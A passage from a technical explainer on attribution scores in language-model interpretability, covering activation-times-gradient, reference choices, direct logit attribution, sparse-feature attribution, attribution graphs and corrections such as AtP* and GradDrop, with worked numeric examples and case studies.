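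The gradient estimate is faster than exact patching, so researchers can run it on more prompts, which can even improve the results. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods for finding the connections between components that a model uses on a task. They kept only the connections each method ranked highest, patched all the others, and compared the remaining logit difference with the full model's. A score of 0 is a perfect match, and random rankings score about 0.7. On the indirect-object task, exact patching scored 0.02 and the gradient estimate 0.03 in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen-2.5 0.5B they scored 0.49 and 0.15. The researchers had run exact patching on fewer examples because it was so slow, and they think this could explain its poor result.

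### What the sum hides

Suppose a component has the activation a = (2, −1) and the gradient is g = (0.5, 1). The attribution vector is (1, −1), and the attribution score is its sum, 0. Removing the whole component may leave m unchanged, as this score predicts, but the score doesn't show that the first coordinate raises m by 1 and the second lowers it by 1.

This matters if the coordinates are two neurons in an MLP layer. The neurons may respond to quite different things, and a layer with a score of 0 could contain two important neurons with opposite effects. If the coordinates are part of an attention head's output, the split between them means very little. We can describe the same two vectors with rotated axes, one of which points along g, and the products are then 0 and 0 because a is perpendicular to g. Rotating the axes changes the entries of the attribution vector but never their sum,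 so for a head only the sum is worth interpreting.

Sparse features are like neurons in this respect, since each is a separate unit with its own activation. Increasing a feature's activation f moves the approximated activation vector along the feature's direction d, so by the chain rule ∂m/∂f = d · g, and the feature's score is

f (d · g)

With f = 5, d = (0.6, 0.8) and the same g as before, d · g is 1.1 and the score is 5.5.

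These scores divide up the score of the whole vector. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, keep the autoencoder's constant b and its approximation error ε alongside the features, which gives

a · g = Σ_i f_i (d_i · g) + b · g + ε · g

The error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. If the reference comes from another prompt, b cancels and each feature's score is (f − f_ref)(d · g).

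Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use a simpler formula that doesn't need f. They project the activation onto d and subtract the projection of ā, the average activation over many prompts. Apart from a sign, since they work with the loss, their score is

(g · d) ((a − ā) · d)

The two formulas can disagree when features have overlapping directions. If a = 4d_1 and d_1 · d_2 = 0.5, the projection of a onto d_2 is 2, even though the second feature may be inactive. In that case, the second feature gets credit that belongs to the first.

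Effects can also cancel when one adds scores over token positions or averages them over prompts. Marks and colleagues keep the positions separate for sentences built from a template, where each position always plays the same role, and add the scores over positions for ordinary text. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of the score on each pair of prompts before averaging. The scores of a component that raises m on half of the prompts and lowers it on the other half then don't cancel, but the average no longer shows whether a component favours or opposes the target.

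### Choosing the reference activation

The derivation works for any reference activation, but the choice of reference can change a score a great deal. Suppose a neuron responds to famous buildings. Its activation is 5 on "The Eiffel Tower is in", 4.5 on "The Colosseum is in", and 1 on average over ordinary text. Let m be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and suppose the gradient of m with respect to the neuron's activation is 0.4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt.

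| Reference | a_ref | Score | Effect that the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2.0 | The neuron's entire output |
| Mean over ordinary text | 1 | 1.6 | Its being more active than usual |
| The Colosseum prompt | 4.5 | 0.2 | Its different response to the two buildings |

A zero reference requires no other data, but it credits a component for output that never changes. Nanda found that in GPT-2 small a fixed bias raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", roughly a third of the usual difference between the right and wrong names. A zero reference gives this bias a score of about 1. Because the bias is always the same, its score is 0 when the reference is a mean or another prompt.

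Taking the reference activation from another prompt removes much more. If both prompts require the model to detect, for example, that the text is English and that the next word should be a name, the components that do this have nearly the same activations on both, so their scores are close to zero. A logit difference cancels effects that two outputs share, so combining it with a second prompt isolates a narrow question, such as how the model selects which name to output. The scores then contain no information about how the model determines that the next word should be a name.

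The choice of second prompt therefore affects what the scores measure. Mueller and colleagues give the example of swapping a name for a random one in the indirect-object task. The scores would then measure how the model prefers the right name to a random name, rather than to the other name in the sentence. The two prompts also have to line up token by token, which is easy for "The teacher" and "The teachers" but hard for most real text. Marks and colleagues used activations from a second prompt when they had matched pairs, and used zeros instead when they had only single texts.

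Another reason to use a second prompt is that it sets the component to a value it takes on actual text. An attention head may never output zero or its average, so later layers may behave abnormally when given either. This matters less for sparse features, which are zero on most tokens.

The evidence from Mueller and colleagues is mixed. When they scored connections with the gradient estimate, references from another prompt did better than mean references in all 11 combinations of model and task. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, for instance, the scores were 0.03 and 0.29, where lower is better. However, their evaluation also patches in values from other prompts, which they say favours rankings made in the same way. They also tested one model they had trained to use a known set of connections, so they could check the rankings against the truth. There the mean reference did slightly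 better, at 0.78 against 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single small model is not much evidence, but this was the only test that didn't favour either reference by design.

With two prompts, researchers must also choose which one to take the gradient on. Kramár and colleagues use the prompt that shows the behaviour, to estimate the effect of removing information, while Nanda uses the other prompt, to estimate the effect of adding it. Both multiply the gradient by the same difference in activations, so the two scores agree if the model is close to linear between the prompts.

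### Direct logit attribution as a special case

Scores add up within a layer, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Nanda points out that this does not hold across layers. For example, suppose component 1 outputs 2, and component 2, in a later layer, multiplies that by 1.5 and outputs 3. Let m be the first output plus twice the second, or 8.

Raising the first output by 1 raises m by 1 directly and by another 3 through component 2. Component 1 therefore has a gradient of 4 and a score of 8, while component 2 has a gradient of 2 and a score of 6. Both scores are correct, since zeroing component 1 would reduce m to 0 and zeroing component 2 would reduce it by 6. But the two scores add up to 14, because the 6 that passes through both components counts twice.

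Direct logit attribution avoids this by ignoring every route through a later layer. During the backward pass, the analyst treats the inputs to later layers as constants (a stop-gradient). Component 1 then has a gradient of 1 and a score of 2, and the scores add up to 8.

The same thing works in a full transformer. A layer adds its output F(x) to the residual stream x, so carrying a gradient back past the layer means multiplying it by I + Jᵀ, where J is the derivative of F. The identity matrix I stands for the stream itself and J for the route through the layer. Setting J to zero in every later layer leaves the gradient at the end of the stream unchanged all the way back. With the normalisation frozen, a component at the last position has

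g = γ ⊙ (u_t − u_c) / ρ

and a · g is exactly its direct contribution to the logit difference. An attention head's output is itself a sum over the positions the head attended to, so the same product can be computed for each position separately. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a score of this kind.

Freezing ρ matters more than it might seem. If the backward run differentiates ρ as well, under RMSNorm a component's direct score becomes

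(u_t − u_c) · (γ ⊙ a) / ρ − m (a · x) / (x · x)

where x is the final stream. The fraction at the end is the component's share of the stream. The shares add up to 1, so the scores of all components now add up to m − m = 0. This makes sense, because scaling the whole stream up or down has no effect once the model has normalised it. But it can reverse the sign of a score. A component that directly contributes 1 to a logit difference of 4, and makes up 30% of the stream, gets 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Two programs that both claim to compute activation times gradient can therefore disagree about whether a component favoured the target.

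Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error that freezing introduces in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They subtracted each attention head's output from GPT-2 small's final stream, renormalised the result, and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. The frozen calculation's average error, compared with this true change, was 49% of the average effect. The error was zero in a version of the model they had retrained to work without normalisation. The 49% figure is for a raw logit, whose arbitrary offset partly changes with ρ, so the error for a logit difference is probably smaller.

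### Scoring connections

Component 1's total score of 8 in the example doesn't show how its effect reached the output. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) scored the connections between components instead. For each connection, they multiplied the earlier component's change in activation by the gradient of m with respect to the later component's input. In the example, component 1's direct connection to the output scores 2, and its connection to component 2 scores 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6. The calculation still takes only two forward runs and one backward run. On average across the tasks they tried, their method recovered known circuits better than earlier automated methods.

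The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues also consist of connections, but the weights have a different meaning. A line from feature s to a later feature t has the weight

A_st = a_s w_st

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_st is the derivative of t's preactivation (the sum that goes into its activation function) with respect to a_s. The weight measures the effect on t rather than on m. In the example, the line from component 1 to component 2 would have a weight of 3, which is the whole of component 2's activation.

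Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation factors, and using transcoder features, makes everything between one feature and the next linear, so the weights add up exactly in a real model. Attention then only moves information between positions in fixed proportions, and each transcoder feature adds fixed vectors to the stream in proportion to its activation.

The graph includes the transcoder's errors as extra nodes with no inputs. With these nodes included, each feature's preactivation is exactly the sum of the weights on its incoming edges, and the model's logits on that prompt are unchanged.

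*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) builds similar graphs for GPT-2 and proves that full scores also add up if one counts only the nodes where the graph begins, which are the embeddings and the errors. In the example, component 1 is the only such node, and its full score of 8 equals m.

Ge and colleagues also noticed that trimming a graph after scoring it can leave the scores out of date. Component 1 gets 6 of its 8 points through component 2, so its score no longer holds if component 2 is discarded. They therefore discard weak nodes during the backward run, so that no credit passes through them. On 20 indirect-object prompts, this preserved more of the model's output than trimming after scoring did for graphs of the same size.

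The exact sums apply only to the original run. Ameisen and colleagues changed feature activations in an 18-layer model and compared the effects in the graph's version of the model with those in the real one. The effects matched fairly well one layer later, but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers. Part of the reason may be that transcoders work differently from the MLPs they replace. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids transcoders by tracing the model's own neurons, and reports that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders. On their own measures, Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders, so it is still disputed which is the better unit.

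### Why attention moved the information

Attribution graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they don't explain them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph correctly shows that the earlier "Sally" raised the logit of "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is what needs explaining. Presumably a head attended to it because it follows an earlier "Aunt".

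Ameisen and colleagues had the same trouble with a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to a feature that is active on the text after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. They call their graphs "essentially useless" in cases like these.

Ordinary activation times gradient includes the effect of changing where a head attends, because its backward pass goes through the softmax that sets the attention weights. The linear estimate of that effect can be poor, though. Freezing attention makes the sums exact but leaves this effect out of the explanation.

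Ge and colleagues recover some of it with a second step. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of two vectors, one computed from the current position and one from the position it may attend to, so the score splits exactly into a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. They applied this to a text where "WebM" appears twice and GPT-2 small has to complete the second one after "Web". The first step showed that features for the letter "M" supplied most of the signal. The second showed that the head attended to the earlier "M" because a feature for "Web" at the current position matched a feature at the "M" that represents following "Web".

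The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features and quickly becomes unwieldy. Chen and colleagues trace credit back through both the vectors that determine attention and the information that attention moves.

### The gradient alone

Some methods rank features by the gradient d · g alone. This produces a different list from ranking by activation times gradient, as an example with three imaginary features shows.

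| Feature | Activation f | Gradient d · g | Score f (d · g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, with a moderate effect | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Inactive, but powerful if switched on | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Very active, with almost no effect | 30 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The second feature has by far the largest gradient, but it contributed nothing to the prediction. Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish features that could cause an output from features that did. They recommend the gradient for choosing which feature to switch on to steer a model towards an output, and attribution for explaining an output that has already happened. They think attribution works best on text that the model produced itself, because if someone else chose the target token and the model gave it a very low probability, little in the model caused it.

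Attribution ranks the first feature highest because a high score requires both a strong activation and an effect on m. Ranking by activation alone would put the third feature first.

But with a zero reference, every inactive feature scores zero, even one whose inactivity affects the output. Ameisen and colleagues describe features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that lead it to decline to answer, and that other features suppress when the question is about a well-known person. They found features of this kind by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Suppose such a feature has an activation of 6 for an unknown name and 0 for a famous one, and a gradient of −0.5 for the correct answer over a refusal. For the famous name, its score is 0 with a zero reference, but (0 − 6) × (−0.5) = 3 with the unknown-name prompt as the reference.

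## What the scores have found in single-token predictions

A person completing "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" might reason that Bryant played in Los Angeles, which is in California, whose capital is Sacramento. The prompt mentions neither Los Angeles nor California. Attribution scores can help show whether a model represents these intermediate steps and whether they affect its answer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues used them to study this in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024).

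### The capital of Kobe Bryant's state

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with about a million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. They gave each active feature the score

f (d · ∂m/∂x)

where x is the residual stream at that layer, and f and d are the feature's activation and direction. This is activation times gradient with a reference activation of zero. Their metric m was the target's logit minus either the logit of one specific comparison token or the average logit of all tokens. For "Sacramento" they subtracted the logit of "Albany", which was the most likely wrong answer among capitals that are a single token.

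To check the scores, they ablated every active feature separately, setting it to zero at one position. The five features with the largest effects respond to Kobe Bryant, California, capital cities, Los Angeles, and the Los Angeles Lakers (Bryant's team). The same five had the highest attribution scores, in a different order.

Most of these features would have been hard to find by looking for strong activations. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. The ten features with the largest ablation effects included eight of the ten with the highest attribution scores, but only three of the ten most active. Across this prompt and one other, ablation effects had a correlation of about 0.81 with attribution scores and 0.12 with activations.

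The feature for capital cities probably scored highly because a later layer raises "Sacramento" only when the features for California and for capitals are both active. Removing either feature would then lower "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The score includes this effect because the gradient passes through the upper half of the model. A score that counted only direct contributions would have missed it, since Albany is also a capital and a direct contribution to both logits would cancel.

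The other prompt was "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", with "sad" as the target and "happy" as the comparison token. Attribution and ablation both ranked the same two features highest, one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The model had therefore partly computed John's mood by its middle layer. Some of the most active features, such as one for "be" in phrases like "want to be", were less informative.

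To test whether a feature for Los Angeles would affect any answer about Kobe Bryant, Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the expected answer begins with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest ablation effects, followed by features for rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, which makes sense because a team's home state doesn't determine its rival.

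The researchers admit that the Sacramento example is "somewhat cherry-picked". With some other comparison tokens, the top features related more broadly to trivia questions or places. They suspect that these features lead the model to name a city rather than write something uninformative, such as a repetition of the question. Subtracting the logit of "Albany" removes much of the credit that features get for leading the model to name a city at all.

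The ablation results also changed with the comparison token, because ablation measures the effect on the same m. So close agreement between attribution and ablation is not evidence that an analyst has chosen a good comparison token.

On some other prompts, the top features mostly represented the words of the prompt or the model's output, rather than interesting steps in between. Templeton and colleagues think the relevant computation happened before or after the layer they studied. The correlations come from only two prompts, so it isn't clear how often the method works this well.

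Two years later, Arora and colleagues got a similar result in a different model without using an autoencoder. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They scored each MLP neuron in every layer by multiplying its activation by a gradient computed with the attention patterns, normalisation factors and some other nonlinear parts frozen. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons scored above their threshold. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital and saying "Austin".

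They then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a constant. This changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for states. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Rescaling a single neuron for saying a capital changed most of the 50 answers from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

Arora and colleagues used the sum of the five highest logits as their metric, with no comparison token. A comparison with another capital would probably have given less credit to the neurons that promote capitals in general, because they should raise the logit of every capital. The rescaling experiments are good evidence that most of the groups matter, but the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand from a much longer list.

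### Features that favour "No"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses attribution scores to explain a choice between "Yes" and "No". The researchers computed a vector for each of 500 concepts, such as bread or justice. They added one of these vectors to the residual stream at layer 37 of Gemma3-27B, a 62-layer open model from Google, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A second language model judged the replies. Gemma reported an injected thought in nearly 40% of trials with an injection and in none without one.

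The researchers scored transcoder features from the MLP layers after the injection. They took the activations at the last position of the prompt, just before the reply, and computed

f (d · (u_Yes − u_No))

This score estimates a feature's direct contribution, so it requires no backward pass. A negative score means the feature pushes the model towards "No". The researchers selected the 200 features with the most negative scores and the 200 with the most positive, and changed the activations of each set on 100 randomly chosen concepts, with ten trials each.

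| Experiment | Features favouring "No" | Features favouring "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Inject a concept, but reset the features to their values without an injection | Detection falls from 39.5% to 10.1% | No meaningful change |
| Inject nothing, but give the features their values from a run with an injection | Detection rises to as much as 25.1% | Detection stays near zero |

The study uses "ablation" to mean resetting a feature to its value without an injection, rather than to zero. Many of the features favouring "No" are most active when there is no injection, so resetting them makes them more active. This is why the 10.1% figure reflects fewer "Yes" answers rather than more.

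Suppose one of these features has an activation of 4 without an injection and 2 with one. Each unit of activation changes the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit by −0.5. With the injection, the feature's score is 2 × (−0.5) = −1. Setting its activation to zero would raise the logit difference by 1, but resetting it to 4 would lower the difference by 1. Measured against the run without an injection, the feature's score is (2 − 4) × (−0.5) = +1. The feature favours "No", but it is less active with the injection, which helps explain why the model answered "Yes".

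The study calls these features gates. The highest-ranked gate, in layer 45, tends to be active just before an emphatic "no", as in "I can't say no". The results suggest that Gemma answers "No" by default and that an injection leads to "Yes" mainly by weakening this default. Even without an injection, turning down the gates made the model falsely report an injected thought in up to a quarter of trials.

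Changing the features favouring "Yes" did almost nothing, even though they had the most positive scores of all. This also rules out a simpler explanation of the first result, that changing any 200 high-scoring features would disrupt the answer.

Part of the reason may be that the score uses a feature's whole activation, while the experiments change only the part due to the injection. A feature with an activation of 10 both with and without the injection can have a large score, but resetting it to its value without the injection changes nothing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the study reports that injections activate some of the "Yes" features, including ones for exclamations in informal text. Those features must have had little combined effect on the answer, or other parts of the model must have offset it.

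So a high score for "Yes minus No" doesn't identify the features that connect the injection to the answer. The researchers later used a score that also takes account of the injection. For an injection of strength s, it multiplies two rates of change:

(∂m/∂f) × (∂f/∂s)

The first factor is the feature's effect on the output, and the second is its response to the injection. A feature that is always equally active now scores zero, however strongly it raises "Yes". The researchers summed these products over a range of injection strengths, and the highest-ranked gate again stood out. This supports the earlier finding, but both scores measure effects on an output, and neither replaces the direct experiment on the gates.

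Direct contributions also leave out whatever suppressed the gates. The researchers found that features in earlier layers, which they call evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger and suppress the gates. Some respond to particular concepts, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite. When they reset all the evidence carriers they had identified for the highest-ranked gate, the gate's activation roughly doubled.

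No small group of evidence carriers was essential. Resetting about 441,000 of them cut detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, a smaller drop than resetting 200 gates caused. A ranking by direct contribution finds the few features near the output that combine the evidence, but not the many features that supply it.

The study also scored attention heads, this time using a full gradient of the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit. For the 50 heads with the largest scores, the researchers tested whether adding the head's output made the residual stream a better predictor of whether the model would detect a concept. Prediction accuracy changed by an average of −0.1 percentage points. This test measures information rather than causal effect, but removing whole attention layers also had little effect on detection. Resetting the MLP in layer 45, which contains the highest-ranked gate, reduced detection from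 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer.

### How "not" changes the answer

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is", each paired with a version that had "indeed" in place of "not". The "not" prompt called for an answer like "dog", and the "indeed" prompt for one like "frog". The dataset had 648 pairs, made from 162 questions in four phrasings.

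Llama 3.1 8B ranked the right answer above the wrong one on 95.2% of the "indeed" prompts but only 50.5% of the "not" prompts. But in 97.4% of pairs, replacing "indeed" with "not" moved the logit difference in the right direction. Some parts of the model were evidently responding to "not", but often too weakly to change the answer. Attention in the later layers caused some of the errors. When the researchers stopped it from bringing in information from most of the prompt, accuracy on the "not" prompts rose to 67.8%.

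To find the parts that handle negation correctly, they measured each component's direct contribution to the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog" on both prompts. Write C for this contribution. The contrastive score is then

C("not" prompt) − C("indeed" prompt)

Suppose an MLP layer contributes 2 logits in favour of "dog" on the "not" prompt and 1.5 on the "indeed" prompt. Its contrastive score is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, because most of its contribution to "dog" doesn't depend on "not".

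In a second comparison, the researchers ran the "not" prompt twice, once with attention restricted, to test whether an MLP responds to information that attention brings in. They selected the MLPs that ranked in the top ten in both comparisons, most of them between layers 17 and 25. They then used sparse autoencoders to split these MLPs' outputs into features, and computed the same two scores for each feature.

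Zhou and colleagues inspected about 50 features on each of roughly 20 prompts and listed the tokens whose logits each feature raised most. On eight of the prompts, they found a total of 13 interpretable features that promote suitable answers. For operating systems that are not open source, one feature raised "Windows" and ".exe". For places not in Asia, another raised "England", "USA" and "Paris". They conclude that the model builds a representation of the negated category and then promotes its members. The tokens each feature lowered were mostly uninterpretable, so they saw less evidence that these features work by suppressing the wrong answers.

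The token lists are weaker evidence than they may appear, because a feature can only get a high score by raising the right answer relative to the wrong one. If the right answer is "Windows", it isn't surprising that a high-scoring feature promotes "Windows". It is more informative that the feature's other top tokens, such as ".exe", belong to the same subject. The Kobe Bryant study avoids this circularity because it describes features by the texts that activate them, not by the tokens they promote. Zhou and colleagues also tested the role of attention by intervening on it, but they relied on scores and token lists for the individual features.

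On the remaining prompts, either the features had no clear meaning or the autoencoder's reconstruction error received all the attribution. In the second case, the scores identified an MLP layer that helped with the negation, but the autoencoder's features did not account for its contribution.

### What sparse features leave out

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error ε has its own attribution score, ε · g, which can be large even when the approximation looks very accurate.

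Suppose an MLP layer outputs (10, 1) and the autoencoder reconstructs it as (10, 0). The error, (0, 1), has about 1% of the output's squared length. But if the gradient of the logit difference is (0, 2), the layer's score is 2 and all of it comes from the error, because the features reproduce only the large coordinate, which has no effect on this prediction.

The usual training objective doesn't prevent this. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, trained their autoencoders to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps few features active. This objective penalises errors of the same size equally, whether or not their direction affects the next token.

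Their autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer, so they may have missed as much as 35%. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that public autoencoders for three very small Pythia models left 6% to 22% unexplained. Neither range shows how much of a particular prediction the features would miss.

Even as measures of the activations, these percentages can be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a single direction can make up much of the variance in a model's activations. The autoencoders in the study reconstructed that direction almost perfectly, which made the overall figure look good. If w is the direction's share of the variance, then

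unexplained share of everything else ≈ overall unexplained share / (1 − w)

For example, if w is 80% and the autoencoder leaves 10% of the total variance unexplained, it leaves about half of the other 20% unexplained. Handling the dominant direction separately reduced the error in everything else by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models tested.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers use the name "dark matter" for both unexplained variance and the share of attribution that passes through error terms. The two percentages aren't interchangeable. In the example with the output (10, 1), the error makes up 1% of the squared length and 100% of the attribution.

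For a given prediction, the useful number is therefore the error's score, ε · g, shown with its sign next to the feature scores. If the feature scores for a layer add up to 3 and the error's score is −2, the layer raises the logit difference by only 1.

Ablating features one at a time doesn't show what the autoencoder missed. Researchers usually add the autoencoder's error back when they run a model with an autoencoder inserted. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, writes the residual stream as the decoded features plus an error term, which leaves the model's original prediction unchanged. If the autoencoder captures only half of the model's representation of California, setting the California feature to zero leaves the other half in the error term, where it can still affect the answer. The feature's attribution score may then match the ablation result exactly even though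 both understate how much California matters.

Some of this missing information is probably recoverable. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B with ones trained specifically on clinical text. The specialised autoencoders left smaller errors with less linear structure, so the general-purpose ones had apparently missed some ordinary features of clinical text that they could in principle have learned. For a narrow task, it may therefore help to train an autoencoder on similar text. The remaining errors were more nonlinear and may be harder for any sparse autoencoder to capture.

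Another option is to score the model's own components, which have no reconstruction error. For instance, Zhou and colleagues' scores for whole MLP layers don't depend on how well the autoencoder divides up those layers. Arora and colleagues scored neurons, which are much smaller units, and about 200 of them were enough to reproduce nearly all of Llama's preference for the right verb form in their tests. But the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete set of neurons is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

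## Errors of the linear estimate and how gradients are corrected

For sparse features in Claude 3 Sonnet, attribution scores had a correlation of about 0.81 with ablation effects. For whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.006 between the same kind of score and activation patching, which is no better than guessing. A gradient describes the model's behavior at one point, and that behavior can change considerably as an activation moves to its reference value. Many of the worst errors come from a few kinds of operation in the transformer, so changing how the backward pass treats those operations can remove many of these errors.

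### Saturation

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. At x = 6 its output is 0.9975 and its slope is 0.0025, so activation times gradient gives a score of 6 × 0.0025, or about 0.015. Setting x to 0 lowers the output to 0.5, a drop of about 0.50, so the score is more than 30 times too small.

The linear estimate can also be too large. If x is 0 in the original run and 6 in the reference, the slope of 0.25 at x = 0 gives an estimated change of 1.5, three times the true change. With a pair of prompts, switching the prompt on which the gradient is taken can therefore turn a severe underestimate into an overestimate.

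### Normalisation

Direct scores under RMSNorm add up to zero unless the backward run freezes the norm. The reason is that normalisation ignores the length of the final residual stream x, so m(λx) = m(x) for every λ > 0. Two steps complete the proof:

1. Differentiating both sides with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives x · ∇m(x) = 0.
2. Since x = Σ_k c_k, it follows that Σ_k c_k · ∇m(x) = 0.

Each term in the last sum is one component's direct score, so the scores cancel however large m is. The cancellation is not quite exact in real models, because they add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) derives the corresponding result for LayerNorm and calls the loss "relevance collapse".

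Every attention and MLP layer normalises the stream before reading it, so with a zero reference, the effects that pass through a layer also cancel across the components that wrote to its input.

Freezing the denominator during the backward pass prevents the cancellation, but it also discards a real effect. Suppose the final stream is the sum of two orthogonal components, A and B. A supplies the entire logit difference of 4 and 20% of the stream's squared length, and B supplies the other 80%.

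| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the denominator frozen | 4 | 0 |
| Score without freezing | 3.2 | −3.2 |
| True drop in m when the component is removed | 4 | −4.9 |

Removing B shortens the residual stream vector, so the normalisation scales up what is left and m rises from 4 to 8.9. The frozen score is exact for A but captures none of this increase for B, where the unfrozen score at least has the right sign.

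Kramár and colleagues worked out when freezing helps in a toy model that only normalises a vector. If a patch turns the vector by 90 degrees without changing its length, the frozen estimate is exact and the ordinary one is off by the vector's length. If the patch halves the vector without turning it, the ordinary estimate is exact. In general, freezing improved the estimate for large changes of direction and often made it worse for small ones. They expect freezing to be useful for patching a whole residual stream but not for a single head or neuron, which changes the stream only slightly. They didn't test this on a real model.

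### Queries and keys

Before the softmax, an attention head's score for a position is the dot product of a query computed at the current position and a key computed at the position being scored.

If only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid of its attention score, so the earlier example applies. A head that puts nearly all its attention on one word is on the flat part of the sigmoid. Suppose moving all of the head's attention onto that word would raise m by 4. If a new key lowers the word's weight from 0.9975 to 0.5, m drops by about 2, but the gradient estimate of the drop is 0.06.

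AtP*, the improved version of attribution patching that Kramár and colleagues propose, avoids this by recomputing the softmax. For a query, the steps are:

1. Run both prompts and save the queries, keys and attention weights.
2. Combine the query from the reference prompt with the keys from the original prompt, and apply the softmax to get new weights.
3. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of m with respect to that weight, and add up the products.

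In the example, the weight changes by 0.4975 and the gradient is 4, so the corrected estimate is 1.99. The calculation still uses a linear approximation for the steps after the softmax, but it no longer depends on the slope of the softmax where the curve is flat.

Keys are harder to correct for because each one affects every later position that might attend to it. Kramár and colleagues use the fact that when one attention score changes, the other weights keep their proportions to each other. This shortcut lets them correct for all the queries and keys with less computation than two forward runs.

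The correction was tested on Pythia-12B with the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:", using a matching prompt about Beijing as the reference. Plain attribution patching ranked many of the most important queries and keys too low, and the correction fixed most of these cases. It doesn't deal with attention self-repair, in which attention to one position makes up for the loss of attention to another. A separate method, GIM, addresses that problem.

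### Effects that cancel

When a component's effects on m along different routes nearly cancel, a small error on one route can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose a component raises m by 5 directly, but a later layer responds to it and lowers m by 4.5, so the total effect is 0.5. If the gradient overstates the later layer's response by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect.

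AtP* handles this with a procedure called GradDrop. It repeats the backward run once for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero each time. In a model with ten layers, the component in the example would get these scores:

| Layer dropped | Score |
|---|---|
| The layer that carries the −4.95 | 5 |
| The component's own layer | 0 |
| Each of the other eight | 0.05 |

GradDrop adds up the absolute values and divides by nine, because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. The result is 5.4 / 9 = 0.6. The score is this close to 0.5 partly by luck, but it is no longer near zero.

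Kramár and colleagues found that GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three important neurons in Pythia-12B. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if indirect effects cancel most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so presumably two indirect effects cancelled each other.

Taking absolute values removes the sign, which is a drawback for logit attribution. A GradDrop score can show that a component matters, but not whether it favours the target token or the comparison token, so users have to get the sign from exact patching afterwards.

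### Checking what a filter missed

Like plain attribution patching, AtP* is a filter used before exact patching, so it can still miss a component that it ranks too low. Kramár and colleagues added a test for such cases.

One way to check for components that the linear estimate ranked too low is to patch random subsets, each containing 1% or 3% of the components. For every component outside the top ranks, the check compares the average effect of subsets that include it with that of subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect that the linear estimate could have missed. This relies on effects roughly adding up when several components change together.

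The AtP* paper recommends the full method for a single pair of prompts. Over many prompts, it recommends only the softmax correction for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons. Cancellation depends heavily on the exact prompt, so averaging over prompts already removes much of the problem, which makes GradDrop's extra backward passes harder to justify.

The experiments measured how well the methods rank components, so they don't show whether the scores are accurate in logits. AtP* did notably worse on the indirect-object task when patching added information to a prompt instead of removing it, and the researchers have no satisfactory explanation.

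### Integrated gradients

Instead of using the slope at one end, integrated gradients averages the slope along the straight line from the reference activation to the original one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in 2017 for a network's inputs. For an activation a, the score is

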